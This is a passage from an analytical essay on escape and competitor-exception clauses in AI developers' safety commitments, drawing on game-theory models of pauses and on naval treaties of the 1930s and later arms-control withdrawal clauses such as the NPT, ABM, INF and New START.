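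As a pause goes on, the leader has less time to respond to a secret restart, so deterring one takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after month 18.9, when the time to catch up falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates come from assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, but the shrinking response time matters for exception clauses. A developer might safely spend six months checking a claim about its rival at the start of a pause. A year and a half later, the same check would take nearly all of its response time.

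### False alarms

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, nobody races because of a false rumour. Real developers have to judge rivals from leaks, product announcements and test scores, and they will sometimes be wrong.

In the example where racing alone has a payoff of 3, both developers might start out pausing and each review the evidence every quarter for two years. Suppose that each has a 5% chance per review of wrongly concluding that the other is racing, and that any use of the exception is permanent. The pause then survives only if none of the sixteen reviews produces a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.95^16, or about 44%. The agreement will probably collapse even though neither developer ever wanted to race. If the chance of a false alarm is 1%, the pause survives about 85% of the time.

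This calculation assumes the developers make their mistakes independently. If both always believed the same false rumours, there would be only eight separate chances of failure, and the pause would survive 66% of the time at the 5% rate.

An expiry date on each use of the exception can keep both developers paused for longer. If each use lasts one quarter and the other developer tolerates it, then with a 5% false-alarm rate both developers pause in an average of 7.2 of the eight quarters, compared with 5.2 if any use is permanent. This benefit depends on the company being able to reverse what it did under the exception, for example by restoring a filter it removed. Publishing model weights doesn't meet that condition, because the company can't recall them.

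Demanding stronger evidence also reduces false alarms, but it means missing some real ones or noticing them late. A rival can exploit a strict standard by refusing to answer questions, as Japan did when asked about its battleships before other naval powers used their matching clause in 1938.

### What it should cost to use the exception

Another way to limit an exception is to penalize its use. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why trade agreements often do this. In their model, two identical countries agree to keep trade barriers low. Industries in both countries lobby for protection in each period, and neither government can predict how strong that pressure will be in future. Without an escape clause, each government cooperates because cheating would end cooperation forever.

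That threat can deter racing even when the payoff from racing alone is 5. Suppose the payoffs in the AI example apply afresh each quarter. A developer that races gains 1 this quarter and loses 3 in every later quarter, so it will keep pausing if it values the next quarter more than 25% as much as the current one. But future losses matter much less to a developer that thinks winning the race would end the competition for good. In the trade model, cooperation is at risk when a sudden surge of lobbying makes cheating worth more than all the future cooperation it would destroy.

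An escape clause lets a government raise its barriers during such a surge, pay a penalty and then return to the agreement. The government keeps its promise when the temptation to cheat is smaller than the penalty, and uses the clause when the temptation is larger, as long as the penalty is less than the value of staying in the agreement. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe surge destroys the agreement. The government has to pay visibly so its partner knows it intends to cooperate again. An international body only has to confirm the payment.

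The history of trade rules offers some support. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Countries used that clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. From 1970, they used the rules against "dumping" (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which didn't require compensation, more than 2,000 times. Negotiators later made the main clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. These counts don't prove that countries chose anti-dumping rules to avoid compensation or retaliation, however. Other researchers argued that companies preferred anti-dumping cases because they were more likely to win them. Rosendorff and Milner reply that governments rejected escape-clause petitions more often because granting them meant compensating exporters or facing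 retaliation.

In the AI example where racing alone yields 5, treated as a single decision, no flat penalty can deter an opportunist and still leave an honest developer a worthwhile exception. A flat penalty c applies to any developer that uses its exception, whatever the reason. An opportunist whose rival is pausing gains 1 by racing, since it gets 5 instead of 4, so the penalty deters it only if c is above 1. An honest developer whose rival really is racing also gains 1 by using the exception, since it gets 1 instead of 0, so it will use the exception only if c is below 1.

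This problem doesn't arise in the trade model because a government needs no particular excuse to raise trade barriers. Its partner tolerates the higher barriers as long as the government pays. But a competitor exception is supposed to depend on a fact about the rival, so it makes more sense to penalise developers for getting that fact wrong.

Suppose an independent verifier checks each claim, and a developer is penalized only if the verifier rejects its claim. If the verifier rejects half of false claims and a tenth of true ones, any penalty between 2 and 10 works. With a penalty of 4, the opportunist loses 2 on average, which is more than its gain, while the honest developer loses only 0.4. The verifier doesn't have to be very accurate, but it must reject false claims more often than true ones. A company that judges its own claims will rarely reject them, so even a heavy penalty would deter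 few false claims. Evidence tests like those in Anthropic's policy have this problem unless someone outside the company applies them.

### When expecting the exception brings it about

A developer that doesn't want to race may still use its exception because it expects its rival to do so. If the payoff from racing alone is 3 and each developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will race, both will race, and each will conclude that its fears were justified. Vague wording makes this more likely, because a developer that can't tell what would trigger its rival's exception may assume that almost anything could.

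In this model, a modest penalty for using the exception makes the pause more stable. If using the exception lowers a developer's payoff by c, pausing is best whenever the rival pauses with probability at least (1 − c)/2. A penalty of 0.5 therefore reduces how confident each developer must be that the other will pause from 50% to 25%, though racing is still the better response to a rival that is certain to race.

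But a well-chosen cost may not be enough. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) shows this for currencies. In its model, governments fix their exchange rates but can devalue in a crisis, at a political cost. Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, and they set them higher if they expect a devaluation, because it would raise prices. The higher wages cause unemployment unless the government devalues, so it devalues in response to smaller shocks, and the expectation comes true.

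In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, an escape clause with the same political penalty for devaluing can lead to two different results, depending on what people expect, which the clause itself doesn't determine. The chance of a devaluation in any period is 13.5% if people expect few devaluations and 44.6% if they expect many. On his scale, the loss is 1.90 in the first case and 2.65 in the second, compared with 2.16 under a permanently fixed exchange rate. So having the clause is better than having none if people expect the government to use it rarely, but worse if they expect frequent use.

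This doesn't happen to every government. In another of Obstfeld's examples, the government has little incentive to devalue by surprise and dislikes inflation fairly strongly, and a suitable cost produces a single, good result. *When Are Fixed Exchange Rates Really Fixed?* similarly finds that self-fulfilling attacks on a currency are possible at intermediate levels of public debt but not when debt is low enough.

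For AI developers, the equivalent of high wages would be preparations to race. A company that expects its rival to use an exception might train the forbidden model in advance, reserve more chips or move staff away from safety work. The company then has more to lose by waiting, and its rival sees the preparations as evidence of a race. A company with a comfortable lead and plenty of money could ignore more of these signs than one that needs a new product to pay its bills.

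In *Racing to Ruin*, another model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), the outcome depends on what firms expect of each other. A firm that stops developing cannot restart, and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium is an endless race. At intermediate levels, endless racing and an immediate joint stop are both stable. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

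Faster news of a rival's stop can make a joint stop harder before it makes it easier. In an example with a very dangerous technology, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Both can still agree to stop at once if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If the average delay is shorter, each firm prefers to keep going until it can confirm that the other has stopped, so the joint stop fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay is below about 0.6 periods. An exception clause could create the same deadlock if it let each company wait to restore its safeguards until its rival had provably restored its own.

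### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but the real race has more. If five developers each had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of eight quarterly reviews, and one false alarm were enough to end the pause, the pause would have a 13% chance of lasting through all eight reviews.

The models also treat each company or country as a single decision-maker. Rosendorff and Milner come closest to modeling internal politics, because their governments respond to domestic lobbying, but nobody in these models has to persuade a board or overrule a safety team. The worked example allows only pausing or racing, which omits the important option of loosening one safeguard and keeping the rest. The remaining safeguards would make each use of the exception less harmful, and probably less alarming to the rival.

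The models include little about people outside the companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. An exception that makes sense for both companies may therefore still be bad for everyone else.

Finally, the models take the payoffs as given, but much of the disagreement about AI is over what those payoffs are. One developer may believe that racing alone has a payoff of 3, while its rival, less worried about losing control, believes the payoff is 5. The rival will race whatever the first developer does. If the first developer knows this, it will race too, although it would have kept its promise with a partner that shared its fears.

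## Naval treaties that let members match a rival, 1930–1938

The naval powers of the 1930s wrote a competitor exception into a treaty and used it, or its successor, in 1936 and 1938. Their actions are evidence of how governments behave once they have such an exception, which models can't show.

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed the London Naval Treaty on 22 April 1930. All five agreed not to start replacement battleships before 1937, with an allowance for France and Italy. Only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan accepted Part III, which capped their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* lists limits of 150,000 tons of destroyers each for the United States and Britain, 105,500 tons for Japan, and 52,700 tons of submarines for each of the three. France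 and Italy stayed out of Part III because they could not settle their differences. Britain feared that a race between them would threaten it in the Mediterranean, and a New Zealand Herald editorial, *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936), says the three members added Article 21 as an afterthought for that reason.

Under Article 21, a member first had to judge that new building by a power outside Part III had "materially affected" its national security. It then had to tell the other two members how much extra tonnage it needed, in which categories, and why, but it didn't need their consent. The other two could make a proportionate increase in the same categories, and had to consult each other promptly. Building by another member could not trigger the article. Similarly, a company's competitor exception usually concerns a rival that never promised the company anything.

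### The first uses, in 1936

On 15 July 1936 Britain gave notice that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap by the end of the year. The New Zealand Herald's editorial pointed to more than 70 submarines that European powers outside Part III had begun or planned. It also mentioned that Britain's wartime destroyers were wearing out together, with only 27 new ones due to replace 117, a problem that had little to do with any rival. Britain had made up its mind months before it gave notice. *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* (Davis, 1936) reported the plan to Washington on 3 February.

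The United States "very reluctantly" kept 40,000 tons of its own old destroyers. Japan's proportionate share was about 28,000 tons, but it didn't have enough old destroyers to fill it. *OLD NAVAL VESSELS* (Horowhenua Chronicle, 1936) reported that Japan proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. Britain had not named submarines in its notice, and the US Navy Secretary said keeping them would violate the treaty.

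The Americans found a solution by suggesting that Japan use Article 21 on its own account. In December, *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* recorded the State Department's assurance that Japan could be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, as long as it used the article. Japan cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation" without mentioning any country's new ships. Britain was just as vague that month when it used the article to keep five old cruisers. Hansard (1936), the official record of debates, reports that the navy minister, Samuel Hoare, told Parliament that the general international situation had deteriorated. Japan responded by keeping one cruiser of 3,120 tons.

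The members took proportion more seriously than the trigger. Within six months of the first notice, they had stopped citing new building by an outsider, the trigger's only factual part, and none of them made an issue of it. The stakes were low, though, because the ships were old and the limits were due to expire on 31 December anyway.

### The safeguarding articles of the 1936 treaty

Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. On 25 March, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that replaced caps on total tonnage with limits on the size of individual ships. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (New Zealand General Assembly, 1936) limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Members had to send each other their annual building programmes and the details of each ship, then wait four months before starting to build it.

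Under an exception that required no judgement about anyone's security, the gun limit would rise from 14 to 16 inches if any of the five powers in the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. Britain, which had pushed hardest for the smaller gun, gained least from the exception. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, so it built three more ships with 14-inch guns. The United States still had time to change its design.

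The exception for larger ships was Article 25. It applied if a power outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. A member that wanted to respond had to notify the others, stating exactly how far it meant to depart from the limits and why. The members then had three months to consult and try to keep any departures to a minimum. After that each was free to depart, unless they had agreed otherwise. (Navy General Board has it that all the members had to agree to a departure, but the article contains no such condition.)

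Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances that, in a member's own opinion, affected its security. It let the member change only its building programme for the current year, so the member could not use it to exceed the 35,000-ton limit.

The seven questions show where the newer exception was tighter than the old one and where it was looser:

| Question | Article 21 (1930) | Article 25 (1936) |
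|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New building by an outsider that affects a member's security | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits |
| Who decides | The member using it | No arbiter, so in practice each member |
| Evidence | No standard, only reasons | No standard, only reasons |
| Notice | To the other two members, with no waiting period | To all members, three months ahead |
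| How much it may relax | Whatever increase the member says it needs; the others may match it in proportion | Whatever the member considers necessary, after consultation |
| Remaining floor | Limits on battleships and on categories not named in the notice | Members must still share each ship's details before starting it |
| Return | None before the treaty ends in 1936 | None before the treaty ends in 1942 |

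Article 24 of the 1936 treaty let a member at war suspend its obligations, but required the members to consult about a date for resuming them when the fighting stopped. Article 25 had no similar requirement if a rival scrapped its oversized ships.

### Acting on suspicion in 1938

On 7 February 1938 Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning ships over the limits, according to Hansard (1938). One member, in a question, mentioned battleships of 43,000 tons. Two days earlier Britain, the United States and France had asked Japan for assurances that it was not building or planning such ships. Britain wrote that without a satisfactory reply by 20 February, it would be "compelled to assume" that Japan had begun or authorised them, according to the note printed in Manawatu Standard's *TEXT OF NOTES* (1938).

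Japan refused on 12 February. It argued that it had never signed the treaty, that nobody could logically infer from its silence that its ships were oversized, and that a country with a smaller navy could not risk disclosing its plans. Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED*, a newspaper report of the reply, adds that Japan offered to discuss limits on total tonnage instead.

In private the three governments were much less certain than Britain's note implied. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that France had been unable to establish that Japan was building such ships. On 8 March the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" and that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection". Norman Davis, who had led the American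 delegation in 1936, thought the United States could not certify that the trigger had occurred and preferred Article 26, according to *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*. But the US Navy wanted the limit on battleship size lifted, and only Article 25 would do that.

Hull still thought Article 26 was legally safer, but gave way. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he suggested justifying Article 25 on the ground that Japan's refusal left "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Officials knew they could not prove the original trigger, so they used Japan's silence, which they could prove, as the trigger instead.

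Japan had one more chance to give assurances about its shipbuilding. Johnson reported that its ambassador in London had asked, on his own initiative, what would be enough. The Foreign Office wanted a statement that Japan had not built, was not building and did not intend to build ships over the limits while the treaty lasted. It also wanted Japan's maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warning of any change. Japan could have received the same information in return, and nobody would have had to publish the figures. British officials were not hopeful and suggested giving notice immediately and using the three months for any further talks.

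By 1 April Britain and the United States had both given notice. Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH* reported that France declined to do so unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. The United States at first wanted no new limit at all. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that, at a meeting on 12 April, the French warned that having no limit would encourage European navies to build, and the British pressed for a limit, "even a high one". On 3 May Hull accepted a limit of 45,000 tons, the lowest the United States could accept, and agreed to keep the 16-inch gun limit. He later told Kennedy that Washington had accepted a limit largely because of the British arguments.

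The three countries signed the new limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June. Duff Cooper, by then the navy minister, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted and that for the time being Britain would build nothing over 40,000 tons (Hansard, 1938).

### What Japan was building

The suspicion was correct. In November 1937 Japan had begun building, in secret, the battleship *Yamato*, with 18.1-inch guns. Navy General Board puts the ships of her class at more than 69,000 tons. That figure may include fuel, which the treaty's measure left out, but the ships were far over the limit either way. They were also far larger than Britain and the United States believed. Both had assumed at least 43,000 tons.

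The new limit did not match the ship that had prompted it. The US Navy had been considering faster and larger battleships since late 1937, and its first sketches were for ships of just over 49,000 tons. Hull said the 45,000-ton figure came from a "careful study of our needs". The Americans sincerely feared Japan, but they also wanted a bigger ship for their own reasons, and Article 25 did not require them to separate these motives.

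The Allies were right about Japan, but that doesn't show they had a good way of finding out. Japan had refused for years to share its building plans, and it might well have refused in 1938 even if it had been building nothing over 35,000 tons. Suppose the Allies had thought it 60% likely that Japan was building oversized ships, and that Japan would refuse to answer 95% of the time if it was and 80% if it wasn't. Its refusal should then have raised their estimate only to 64%. AI companies also keep unreleased models secret for ordinary commercial reasons, so a rival's silence would be similarly weak evidence that it was cutting corners on safety.

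A good argument against requiring proof is that Japan could then have held its rivals to 35,000 tons by keeping *Yamato* hidden, and battleships take years to build. When proof is unavailable, asking the rival for assurances is a reasonable substitute, especially if the rival can answer confidentially and get the same information in return.

The notices also gave Japan an excuse to build bigger ships. Japanese naval circles said in April that Japan would have to do so if other countries went above 35,000 tons, although it was already building a ship above that size.

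### A working system or a collapse

Hull reported in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that early in 1937 Britain planned to warn Japan that provoking the use of the exception would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". The system survived for a while after the powers used the exception. Germany accepted the 45,000-ton limit on the day the others signed, and the Soviet Union did so a week later. Italy, which had stayed out of the 1936 treaty, joined the revised arrangement in December 1938, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). A withdrawal clause like those in later arms-control treaties would have let the United States leave altogether. Article 25 instead kept it in talks for three months with two governments that wanted a limit, and it eventually accepted one.

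The other reading is that very little naval limitation was left to save. Hall's Oxford thesis on the naval treaties (1982) dates the end of naval limitation to 1936. The encyclopedia entry *London Naval Treaties* calls that year's treaty "powerless" without Japan, Germany and Italy. The treaty did not cap total tonnage, so a member could build as many 45,000-ton battleships as it could afford. Even Britain's restraint was due in large part to its dockyards, which could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide. Britain renounced the treaty when war came in 1939.

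The second reading explains the arms race better, since neither treaty slowed the construction of *Yamato*. But Article 25 could govern only the members' dealings with one another, and there it had a modest effect. The United States gave up its demand for unlimited ships and guns, and the other members knew months in advance roughly what it would build. This was less than the 1930 treaty had offered, because the right to respond "in proportion" was gone and each member could now decide for itself how much was necessary.

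This case shows that governments can use a competitor exception without abandoning their agreement. It also shows that they can act on suspicion when the exception requires a fact, even if officials know the difference. One case can't show how often either happens, or what the United States would have done without Article 25. The United States might have kept to 35,000 tons, or it might have left the treaty and built the 49,000-ton ship. The approach of war would have strained any agreement.

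The comparison with AI is weakest on timing and membership. Three months of talks mattered little when a battleship took years to build, but an AI company could lose much of its lead in that time. A company that uses a clause like OpenAI's, which lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor, also has no fellow members to notify or to persuade it to accept a limit.

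## Arms-control withdrawal clauses and how states have used them

Few arms-control treaties since the 1930s have let a member stay in the treaty while exceeding a limit to match a rival. Most instead let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union introduced this wording in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Negotiators reused it in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union also used it in the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles, and the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

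### Where the formula came from

The formula began as something close to a competitor exception. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) recount in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* that the negotiators of 1963 discussed three grounds for leaving: a member breaking the treaty, an outsider carrying out tests that threatened a member's security, or an explosion that nobody could trace. The obvious outsider was China, which tested its first bomb a year later, but the Soviet Union did not want the text to single China out. The phrase "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" covered China without naming it, but also covered much else.

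In the NPT talks, the Americans wanted a withdrawal clause because they expected the Senate to insist on one. The Soviets thought it unnecessary because they believed any state could leave any treaty, and they worried that listing conditions would imply that states could not leave otherwise. The compromise recognises each member's sovereign right to leave but attaches conditions, two of which were new. A departing member must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other members, and it must describe the events it thinks have endangered it.

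Brazil objected to the first condition and Romania to the second. According to Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, the Soviet delegate replied that the treaty's effectiveness was bound up with the Council's responsibility for international peace. (George Bunn had served on the American delegation.)

Countries without nuclear weapons also disagreed about how broad the withdrawal clause should be. Egypt wanted members to be able to leave only if someone broke the treaty or supplied nuclear weapons to another state. Nigeria wanted to add events "likely to jeopardize" a country's "national interests", which would have covered almost anything. Neither succeeded. West Germany and Italy wanted to be free to leave if NATO dissolved, and the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, mentioned that as a possible ground, along with the outbreak of war. The negotiators had agreed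 on the wording but not on which events it covered. Nielsen and Simpson find that the negotiators gave little thought to a member that might leave when nobody had broken the treaty and no outsider had threatened it.

### What a state must do to leave

The texts of the ABM Treaty (1972) and the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) have nearly identical withdrawal clauses. They double the NPT's notice period but leave out the Security Council. Other treaties vary the terms further:

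| Treaty | Notice | Who must be told | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 3 months | All members | None |
| NPT, 1968 | 3 months | All members and the Security Council | Statement of the extraordinary events |
| ABM, 1972 | 6 months | The other party | Statement of the extraordinary events |
| INF, 1987 | 6 months | The other party | Statement of the extraordinary events |
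| Ottawa landmine convention, 1997 | 6 months, or until the end of an armed conflict | All members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council | Full explanation |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 3 months | The other party | None |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | The other party | Statement of the extraordinary events |

Every clause built on the 1963 formula is self-judging, because a member may leave "if it decides" that the events have occurred. The duty to give reasons limits this discretion a little. Nielsen and Simpson cite the treaty lawyer Anthony Aust, who argued that a state required to describe the events must at least have grounds for its decision. Other governments can then examine and object to those grounds.

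Experts disagree about what the Security Council can do when a state gives notice of withdrawal from the NPT. Nielsen and Simpson think the Council may review and judge the state's reasons but cannot veto the withdrawal. Bunn and Rhinelander argue that it can delay or stop a withdrawal that threatens international peace. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the power Bunn and Rhinelander describe comes from the UN Charter, and the NPT only ensures that the Council hears of the withdrawal in time to use it. The Council can use that power only if all five permanent members vote in favour or abstain.

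Withdrawal frees a state from all of a treaty's limits, and the clauses don't require it to rejoin if the danger passes. This makes withdrawal a much cruder exception than the naval powers' matching clause, which kept the states that used it in the treaty. The advantage of withdrawal is that a government can't easily do it unnoticed.

The Ottawa convention, which bans antipersonnel landmines, lets a member withdraw without citing an extraordinary event, as long as it explains its reasons. But if the member is engaged in an armed conflict when the six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. This is the opposite of an ordinary emergency exception, which loosens a commitment when the danger is greatest. The drafters had a good reason for this rule, because a ban on a weapon would do little good if armies could drop it as soon as they had a war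 to fight.

### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted full inspections in 1992, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *DPRK Announces NPT Withdrawal*. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not confirm that it had declared all its nuclear material. On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, complaining of American preparations for nuclear war and of bias at the IAEA.

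Russia, Britain and the United States, the three governments that formally administer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, responded within three weeks to North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal. They questioned whether its stated reasons were extraordinary events relating to the treaty's subject (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993, *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*). The duty to give reasons had allowed other states to challenge them, but the objection had no legal effect. China would not support a binding order, and the Security Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on the 89th day, just before it took effect.

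Under the Agreed Framework, a deal reached the following year, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for two new reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heating oil a year until the reactors were built. It also claimed that its suspended withdrawal notice gave it a "unique status", with fewer duties than other members. The IAEA's director general later called this status "legally untenable" in his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

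Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* describes how the deal collapsed. In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium, which North Korea denied. The oil deliveries stopped in November. In December North Korea announced it would restart its reactor, cut the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared its withdrawal from the NPT, with "automatic and immediate" effect.

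The DPRK government's *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (2003) blamed the United States for calling the country part of an "axis of evil", singling it out for pre-emptive nuclear attack and stopping oil shipments. These complaints had some basis. Kerr reports that a leaked American review listed North Korea among the countries the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons against, although the Agreed Framework required formal assurances that it would not. But the statement also claimed that North Korea had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons", although an American official had said a week earlier that US intelligence believed the country already had one or two.

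When North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003, it treated the notice it had suspended in 1993 as still running, which left the Security Council a single day to respond (Bunn and Rhinelander, *NPT Withdrawal*). It is uncertain whether this was lawful. The American Society of International Law's *International Law and North Korean Nuclear Testing* concludes that short notice does not necessarily invalidate a withdrawal. Japan, however, still considered North Korea bound after the full three-month notice period had passed in April (VOA, *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw*, 2003).

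The dispute made little practical difference, because the Council did nothing during those three months either. Ford, writing in the Fletcher Forum, says that China kept the Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions after that test and again after a second one in 2009. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times in all.

Several governments later tried to limit this kind of withdrawal. Germany proposed in 2004 that a member should not be able to leave while it was breaking the treaty, or even while others alleged that it was. France wanted departing members to give up the use of nuclear technology they had acquired as members. Neither proposal won general agreement. Germany's addressed a real weakness, because a member that is cheating has a strong reason to leave before inspectors can prove it. But blocking withdrawal over allegations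 alone went too far, since a rival could have trapped an innocent member by accusing it.

### The United States and the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The notes reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* follow the formula closely. In them, the United States said that since 1972 a number of states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing missiles to deliver them. It named no country and gave no evidence for any particular threat. In public Bush was more direct, complaining that the treaty "hinders our government's ability" to develop missile defences.

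The treaty was meant to hinder missile defences, so complaining that it did so amounted to saying that the United States no longer wanted it. The slow spread of missiles over three decades is also an odd example of an extraordinary event. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which Bush cited, were extraordinary but did not involve missiles. Still, Bunn and Rhinelander, who took a strict view of North Korea's exit, considered the American withdrawal lawful. The treaty left the decision to the United States, which stated its reasons and gave the full notice required.

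President Vladimir Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. On 14 June, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force.

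Americans had argued about whether leaving the treaty would start an arms race. Senator Carl Levin, quoted by PBS (2001), predicted an "action-reaction cycle" in offensive and defensive weapons. The Arms Control Association reported that Secretary of State Colin Powell dismissed such fears because the new defences were aimed at "irresponsible" states, not at Russia or China. Powell looked right for several years, but in 2018 Putin unveiled a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and other new weapons, presenting them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. His claim is weak evidence that the withdrawal caused these programmes, since he had reasons to blame Washington and work on the glider went back to Soviet times. But the episode does show that the harms of leaving a treaty can take longer to appear than any notice period.

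### The INF Treaty

The American case for leaving the INF Treaty was much more specific. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty by developing a ground-launched cruise missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 they said Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one, to disguise what it could do. Russia replied that the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, displayed it to journalists, and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. NATO's members backed the American finding, but the public saw very little of the intelligence behind it.

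The United States suspended its participation in the INF Treaty and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and Russia suspended its participation the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The treaty lapsed on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

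A member's breach was one of the three grounds for withdrawal that negotiators had discussed in 1963, and it is hard to argue that one side should stay in a two-party treaty that the other ignores. But the United States had another motive besides Russia's missile. President Donald Trump had complained that China, which was not a party, could build such missiles freely while the United States could not. As in 1938, a government's official reason fitted the clause, but it also had a reason that did not quite fit.

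The US withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did not make Russia comply. Russia promised not to deploy missiles the treaty had banned unless the United States did so first, but in November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. In August 2025 it dropped the promise, citing American deployments. Opponents of the withdrawal could call this predictable, and supporters could answer that Russia had already been building banned missiles while the treaty was in force.

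### Suspension and the end of New START

A state that suspends a treaty temporarily stops carrying out some or all of its obligations, but the treaty continues to exist. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main body of rules on the subject, allows this after another party's serious breach and, much more rarely, after a fundamental change of circumstances. In 2019 the United States relied on the serious breach ground to suspend the INF Treaty during the notice period for its withdrawal.

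The legality of Russia's suspension of New START was more doubtful. The treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation but would not withdraw. He said that the West wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, so Russia would not allow American inspections of such bases. Ukrainian drones had struck one of them, though Washington denied helping. New START has a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension, and the United States called Russia's step legally invalid.

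Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits but would not allow inspections or share data. The United States responded by withholding its own data. The warhead limit still applied on paper, but each side lost much of its ability to check whether the other was respecting it. Outsiders would be in a similar position if an AI company loosened its safeguards, promised to stay below the same level of risk, and stopped publishing its test results.

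New START expired on 5 February 2026 without the United States or Russia having used its withdrawal clause. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, noted that the two countries had no mutual limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades and had only a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a while. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two sides were not talking when the six months ended in August. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

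A few friendlier signals appeared in November, mostly in Russian state media. RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) reported that the US ambassador to NATO thought a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Neither report describes any weapons limits. As of late 2026, the United States and Russia still have no treaty capping their nuclear arsenals.

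### Leaving the landmine ban before a war, and during one

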